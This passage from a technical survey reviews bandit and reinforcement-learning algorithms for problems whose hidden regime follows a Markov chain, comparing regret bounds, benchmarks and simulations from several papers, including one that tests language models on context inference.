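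Theorems confirm that, in principle, the approximation improves quickly as the window gets longer. *Near Optimality of Finite Memory Feedback Policies* (2020) gave what its authors believe was the first explicit rate at which finite-memory policies approach the optimum, for systems whose filters forget their starting beliefs. *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026) adds a bound on discounted reward for a learner that has to estimate the model of the windows from one run of random actions. If all transition probabilities are at least α and all observation probabilities at least β, the loss from using only the last m observations is proportional to (1 − S·α·β)^(m−1). With the running example's values of 0.1 and 0.2, this factor halves about every 17 rounds, far more slowly than the exact figures above fall.

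The theorem's data requirement includes the factor (A/β)^(2m), where A is the number of actions. With two actions and β = 0.2, each extra round in the window multiplies the requirement by at least 100. A longer window therefore reduces the loss from what the summary leaves out, but increases the loss from learning. With two arms and two possible rewards, there are 262,144 possible nine-round windows. The number of votes for regime 1 takes only ten values, but counting votes requires knowing which rewards favour which regime.

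### Networks that learn their own summary

A recurrent neural network can learn during training which parts of the history to keep. Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, trained such networks on two-armed bandits that lasted 300 rounds. In the main version, each arm had its own hidden state, which stayed the same from one round to the next with probability 0.9. The arm gave a reward with probability 0.9 in one state and 0.1 in the other. These probabilities were the same in every training run, so the networks could learn them before the test. A fair comparison is therefore with a player who knows all the parameters, not with a learner who starts without knowing them.

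Kuo and colleagues compared a network trained only to earn reward with one that also learned to predict the next observation and reward. Both networks earned nearly as much as the best belief player. A high return alone is weak evidence of belief tracking, because simple rules can also do well. In the running example, the stay-or-switch rule earns 98% as much as the belief player.

Kuo and colleagues therefore tested whether a second network could translate the internal states into beliefs and back. Translating the recurrent layer into beliefs gave a mean squared error of 0.0003 for both networks. Translating beliefs into the recurrent layer gave an error of 0.103 for the reward-only network and 0.049 for the predictive one. The networks thus contain the information in the belief, plus details of the history that the belief leaves out. Kuo and colleagues warn that a low error in translating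 to beliefs proves little, since even untrained networks can store enough of the history for a second network to work out the belief.

The difference between the two networks affected their returns in a harder task. A tiger hides behind one of two doors and switches doors with probability 0.1 per round. Opening the safe door earns 10, opening the other loses 100, and listening loses 1. When listening identified the tiger's door correctly only 70% of the time, the predictive network came close to the best return and the reward-only network did not. A good player must repeatedly give up reward to get information, as in the safe-and-risky example.

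*Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that a suitable transformer, the architecture behind most language models, can match the best worst-case dynamic regret in changing bandits. It does so by forgetting old data and restarting, like the learners in the previous section, and does not track a belief about the hidden state.

Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, tested people and language models on a related task. In each trial, the player saw one of four made-up words and answered "left" or "right". A correct answer earned $25 or $5, and a wrong one earned nothing. The correct answers for all four words occasionally reversed without warning. A player who had inferred the two hidden contexts could reverse every answer after one error, whereas a player who learned word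 by word would have to make a mistake on each.

Zeng and Wang counted a session as showing inference if accuracy on the trial after the first error was significantly above chance. Untuned open-weight models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families passed this test in 16.2% of sessions. After training on other sequences of the same task, they passed it in 76.1%, and their average accuracy on that trial rose from 0.45 to 0.77. People showed inference more often than the untuned models, and larger models more often than smaller ones. These model families date from 2024, so the 16.2% figure is weak evidence about current systems.

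In sessions that showed inference, accuracy was near zero on the first trial after a switch, then jumped on the second to about 80% for the models and over 90% for people. Part of that jump arises because Zeng and Wang selected the sessions by their accuracy on the second trial. The pattern fits a player who tracks the context, but the task does not require weighing uncertain evidence. Correct answers always earned a reward, so a single zero meant that the context had changed. A player who knew both sets of answers would need to remember only the current context and the latest result.

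## What extra information about the regime is worth

In most of the problems so far, the learner could infer the regime only from the rewards of the arms it pulled. Some learners have more information. The shop owner can count passersby before setting the day's price, and in some problems the size of a single reward reveals the regime.

The running example shows how much such information can add. Suppose the learner sees a signal before each pull that correctly identifies the current regime with probability 0.8. The signal is as informative as a reward, but the regime can't change between the signal and the pull. The table gives the most that a player who knows all the parameters can earn.

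| What the player sees | Average reward per round |
|---|---|
| Its own rewards | 0.659 |
| The signals | 0.699 |
| The signals and its own rewards | 0.710 |
| The previous round's regime | 0.740 |
| The current regime | 0.800 |

Each row can serve as a benchmark, and papers on learners with extra information use different ones.

### Using the belief as a context

LinUCB predicts each arm's reward as a weighted sum of the numbers in the context and estimates the weights by least squares. When expected rewards are linear in the context, its regret is of order √T.

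*Linearizing Contextual Bandits with Latent State Dynamics* (Nelson, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2022) studies contexts that depend on a hidden Markov chain. For example, before a tutoring program picks the next exercise, it might see how long a student took over the last questions, which gives a clue to what the student knows. If b(m) is the probability of regime m given all contexts so far, and μ(m, i) is the unknown mean reward of arm i in regime m, then arm i has expected reward Σ_m b(m)·μ(m, i). This is linear in the beliefs b(m), even if it isn't linear in the context, so the learner can give the beliefs to a linear bandit algorithm in place of the context.

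Suppose arm A averages 0.68 in rounds where the belief in regime 1 is 0.8, and 0.38 in rounds where that belief is 0.3. A straight line through these two points reaches 0.8 at a belief of 1 and 0.2 at a belief of 0. These are A's payout probabilities in the two regimes, which the learner has found without seeing the regime.

To compute the belief, the learner needs the transition matrix and the probability of each context in each regime. Unlike rewards, contexts don't depend on which arm the learner pulls, so every round adds a usable observation. This part of the estimation therefore needs no random exploration phases like those of SEEU. The two algorithms by Nelson and colleagues estimate the hidden Markov model with an online form of expectation-maximisation, then apply LinUCB or linear Thompson sampling to the resulting beliefs.

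Their regret bound is of order √T, but Li and Stoltz point out that it leaves out the error in the estimated beliefs. The bound also requires the beliefs to vary enough in the rounds where each arm is best. Li and Stoltz drop this requirement and include the belief error, which raises the bound to order T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors.

The benchmark is a player who knows all the parameters, forms a belief about the regime from contexts alone, and pulls the arm with the highest expected reward under that belief. Since pulling an arm affects neither the regime nor the contexts, no player who relies on contexts alone can achieve a higher expected reward.

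The larger exponent comes entirely from estimating the beliefs. After t rounds the belief error is of order 1/√t, so the errors add up to about √T over the whole game. They distort the inputs of the regression, and the learner limits the damage with a penalty λ that pulls the estimated weights towards zero. Apart from smaller terms, the regret bound is then

T/√λ + √(λ·T),

where the first term comes from the belief errors and the second from the penalty. Setting λ to √T balances the two. With a million rounds and constants of 1, each term is about 31,600, whereas a learner that knew the beliefs would have a bound of order √T, or 1,000.

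### Why rewards that depend on the regime are harder

The formula Σ_m b(m)·μ(m, i) can be wrong for an arm that the learner chose based on past rewards, because those rewards may contain information about the regime that the contexts don't.

If the contexts in the running example carry no information, the belief based on them is always 0.5, and the formula gives every pull an expected reward of 0.5. But a player who stays with an arm after a win and switches after a loss earns 0.644 per round. A regression on this player's rewards would estimate each arm's average reward probability as 0.644, when the true value is 0.5.

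The difficulty disappears if the expected reward depends on the belief instead of the regime. Li and Stoltz place the result by Nelson and colleagues in this simpler model, and their own T^(3/4) bound also belongs to it. In this model, past rewards give no information about the regime beyond what the contexts give. That is hard to reconcile with the shop, where a customer's decision depends on actual demand and not on what the owner could have inferred from the number of passers-by.

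A learner could include past rewards in its belief, as Zhou and colleagues do for rewards of 0 or 1. It would then need the full reward distribution in each regime while still estimating the rewards. Li and Stoltz consider this hard to do efficiently for general rewards. Their algorithm instead bases its belief on contexts and makes the choice of arm depend less on recent rewards. It divides the game into stages of ℓ rounds.

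1. In each round, the learner sees the context and updates its estimated belief.
2. It calculates each arm's expected reward from this belief and the reward weights from the end of the previous stage.
3. It adds a bonus for uncertainty and pulls the arm with the highest total.
4. At the end of the stage, it re-estimates the reward weights from all rounds so far.

During a stage, past rewards affect the choice of arm only through weights the learner set when the stage began. A hidden Markov filter's dependence on old observations fades, so those rewards soon add almost nothing to what can be inferred from the contexts about the current regime. In a stage of thousands of rounds, the expected reward of nearly every pull is therefore close to the value assumed in the regression. If the learner updated the weights every round, the latest reward would affect the next choice.

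The regression weights belong to particular regimes, so Li and Stoltz also add a step that matches the regime labels each time the learner re-estimates the hidden Markov model.

### The price of the full model

For this algorithm, Li and Stoltz prove a regret bound of order T^(7/8), up to logarithmic factors, that holds with high probability against the same contexts-only benchmark. The learner has to know the horizon T and sets both ℓ and λ to T^(3/4). With a million rounds, this gives 32 stages of up to 31,623 rounds each, and the learner plays the first stage without any reward estimates.

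With these settings, belief errors contribute only about T^(5/8) to the bound. The larger terms come from the heavy penalty and from the gap between the actual regime and the belief. This gap persists from round to round because a regime that the belief gets wrong may last for some time, so the usual proof for LinUCB, which requires errors with mean zero given the past, does not apply. Li and Stoltz instead bound the variance of the total error, using the fact that errors far apart in time are almost uncorrelated. This gives a weaker guarantee against unlucky runs, which increases the exponent of T in the bound. They suspect that a better proof, or an algorithm without stages, could lower the rate to T^(3/4). They prove no lower bound for either model.

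With a constant of 1, the T^(7/8) bound allows an average loss of 0.178 per round over a million rounds. In the running example with the 80% signal, always pulling one arm loses 0.199 per round against the same benchmark, so the guarantee is only slightly better than pulling a single arm.

A player who used past rewards as well as signals would earn about 110 more than this benchmark over 10,000 rounds, and none of that difference counts as regret.

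### A simulated bank

Li and Stoltz tested their algorithm on a problem in which a bank decides whether to call a client, send an email or do nothing. Client profiles come from a public data set of about 30,000 credit card holders. The hidden regime is either inflation, which continues with probability 0.85, or recession, which continues with probability 0.8. The regime affects the mix of clients and how they respond. For instance, calls work better with high-risk clients during inflation and with low-risk clients during recession. Li and Stoltz chose these responses and the switching probabilities by hand, so the test provides little evidence about real clients.

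The baseline was plain LinUCB, which uses each client's profile but ignores the regime. The table shows average regret over 50,000 rounds and 100 runs. One version of the algorithm uses the exploration bonus from the full model's theorem, and the other uses the one for the simpler model. Each entry uses the settings that performed best, chosen after the runs.

| Stage length, in rounds | Full-model bonus | Simpler bonus |
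|---|---|---|
| 1 | 258 | 271 |
| 15 | 252 | 279 |
| 37 | 246 | 288 |
| 224 | 299 | 296 |

Plain LinUCB had a regret of 754 at its best, and its regret grew roughly linearly, so accounting for the regime helped a great deal. Stages did not clearly help, since updating every round worked almost as well as using the best stage length. They may be needed more for the proof than for performance.

The tested settings were also far from those in the theorem, which requires stages of about 3,340 rounds. For this problem, the theorem bounds the belief error at about 3.3 after 50,000 rounds with a failure probability of 5%, although the error can never exceed 2. The simulations left out the belief-error term and tuned the size of the bonus by trial. The bonus size affected regret more than the stage length did. With the largest full-model bonus and updates every round, regret exceeded 4,600, while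 plain LinUCB's regret did not exceed 1,460 at any setting.

### Rewards that reveal the regime

Gafni, Yemini and Cohen (2021), in *Learning in Restless Bandits under Exogenous Global Markov Process*, assume that an arm can't give the same reward in two different regimes. In one of their tests, arm 1 gives 4 or 6 in regime 1 and 10 or 14 in regime 2, so the learner can tell from a reward of 10 on that arm that the regime is 2. Gafni, Yemini and Cohen (2022) published a fuller version under the same title, with detailed proofs. Their main application is a radio user choosing among channels that are all affected by whether a licensed user is active.

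This assumption removes the filtering problem. After each pull the learner knows which regime was in effect, so its belief about the next one is a row of the transition matrix. Estimation errors no longer carry over from one belief to the next. There are only as many beliefs as regimes, and the learner only has to find the best arm to play after each regime. Since every arm reveals the regime, the learner has no reason to pull an arm just to identify it.

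If the learner could observe past regimes, it could estimate the transition matrix by counting transitions. In the running example, the standard error of the estimated switching probability would then be 0.3/√n after n rounds, compared with about 1.6/√n from arm A's rewards alone. The learner would therefore need about 1/28 as many rounds for the same accuracy.

The benchmark knows the transition matrix, the mean rewards and the previous regime. After regime m, it plays the arm with the highest value of

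V(m, i) = Σ_n P(m, n)·μ(n, i).

Gafni and colleagues describe this benchmark as following the best arm at each step, but its formula chooses the arm using the previous round's regime, not the coming round's. In their first test, arm 2 has the higher mean reward in regime 1 (7 against 5), and arm 1 has the higher mean reward in regime 2 (12 against 10). Regime 2 follows regime 1 with probability 0.6, so after regime 1 the benchmark plays arm 1, which has an expected reward of 9.2 against 8.8 for arm 2. After regime 2 it plays arm 2, because regime 1 follows with probability 0.75.

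This player averages 8.56 per round, compared with 8.33 for the best fixed arm and 9.22 for the state-aware player. Like the learner, it cannot foresee switches, so the linear-regret argument does not apply. A learner that matches it still earns about 0.67 less per round than the state-aware player.

Gafni and colleagues prove regret of order log T against this benchmark, for fixed gaps. Within a regime, each arm's rewards follow a Markov chain, so a short sample can mislead. Their algorithm, LEMP, explores each arm in blocks that are each four times longer than the last. It starts recording a new block only when the reward that ended the arm's previous block recurs, so that the recorded blocks together act like one uninterrupted sample. LEMP keeps exploring until the number of samples of each arm in each regime reaches a multiple of log t, which is larger when the gap between the arms' values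 is smaller. The learner has to know a lower bound on this gap in advance.

The benchmark uses only each arm's long-run mean in a regime and ignores how the arm's last reward helps predict its next one, so it is not optimal. Gafni and colleagues chose it because finding the optimal policy is PSPACE-hard.

In all four simulated settings, LEMP had lower regret than a version that explored every arm equally and a version that exploited only the arm with the highest average reward. But the simulations used an exploration constant of 6, while the theorem requires at least 8,192 in the first setting. With that value, LEMP would still be exploring after a million rounds.

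### Linear rewards without noise

In *The Restless Hidden Markov Bandit with Linear Rewards and Side Information* (Yemini, Leshem and Somekh-Baruch, 2019), the learner chooses an arm and a list of numbers a, such as the share of time a radio spends on each frequency in a channel. The reward is the sum of the products a_j·θ_j, where the list θ gives the current rate on each frequency. The arm and the hidden regime determine the probability of each possible θ. There can be any finite number of regimes.

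The learner knows which lists are possible for each arm in each regime, but not how likely they are. For any given arm, no list is possible in more than one regime, so knowing the list θ would reveal the regime. But the learner sees only the total reward, and different lists can give the same total. Suppose θ is (1, 3) in regime 1 and (3, 1) in regime 2. The choice a = (1, 1) gives a total of 4 in both regimes. Changing it slightly to (1, 0.99) gives 3.97 in regime 1 and 3.99 in regime 2, so the learner can tell the regimes apart.

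Yemini and colleagues prove that a small random change to *a* almost always separates all the possible lists. The learner shrinks these changes over time, quickly enough to keep the total regret they add below any amount chosen beforehand. Identifying the regime in every round therefore adds only bounded regret.

The method depends on noiseless rewards. In the simulations, the changes shrink in proportion to t^(−1.5), which is a billionth after a million rounds, so the learner would have to read its rewards to at least about nine decimal places. For rewards with additional noise, Yemini and colleagues suggest a model in which the learner is told the previous regime.

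Their regret bound is of order log T for a fixed problem, measured against a player who knows all the parameters and the previous regime. It does not depend on the number of corners of the set of allowed choices of a. One of these corners is always optimal because the reward is linear. With 100 frequencies, each of which can have any share from 0 to 1, there are 2^100 corners, too many to try. The learner instead estimates how likely each list θ is and uses this to calculate the expected reward of every choice. In simulations with 32 corners, estimating a separate reward for each corner led to about ten times as much regret.

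### Comparing the guarantees

The rates below omit logarithmic factors, except where the rate itself is log T.

| Work | Information about the regime | Main assumptions | Benchmark | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nelson and colleagues | Contexts | Expected reward linear in the belief; hidden Markov model known; varied beliefs for each arm | Best arm under the contexts-only belief | √T |
| Li and Stoltz, simpler model | Contexts | Expected reward linear in the belief; beliefs learnable from contexts | Best arm under the contexts-only belief | T^(3/4) |
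| Li and Stoltz, full model | Contexts | Reward depends on the regime; beliefs learnable from contexts; fast forgetting | Best arm under the contexts-only belief | T^(7/8) |
| Gafni and colleagues | Each reward reveals the regime | Different possible rewards in each regime; known lower bound on the gap | Best arm given the previous regime, using long-run means | log T |
| Yemini and colleagues | Each reward reveals the regime after a small change to the choice | Noiseless linear rewards; known possible lists θ, different in each regime | Best choice given the previous regime | log T |

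Regret rates measured against different benchmarks cannot be ranked. The logarithmic rates rely on rewards that reveal the regime, so they do not mean that these algorithms would beat the others on the same problem. In the running example, the player who knows the previous regime earns 0.740 per round, while a learner that sees only its own rewards can earn at most 0.659. Under any algorithm, the learner's regret against that player would grow by at least 0.081 per round.
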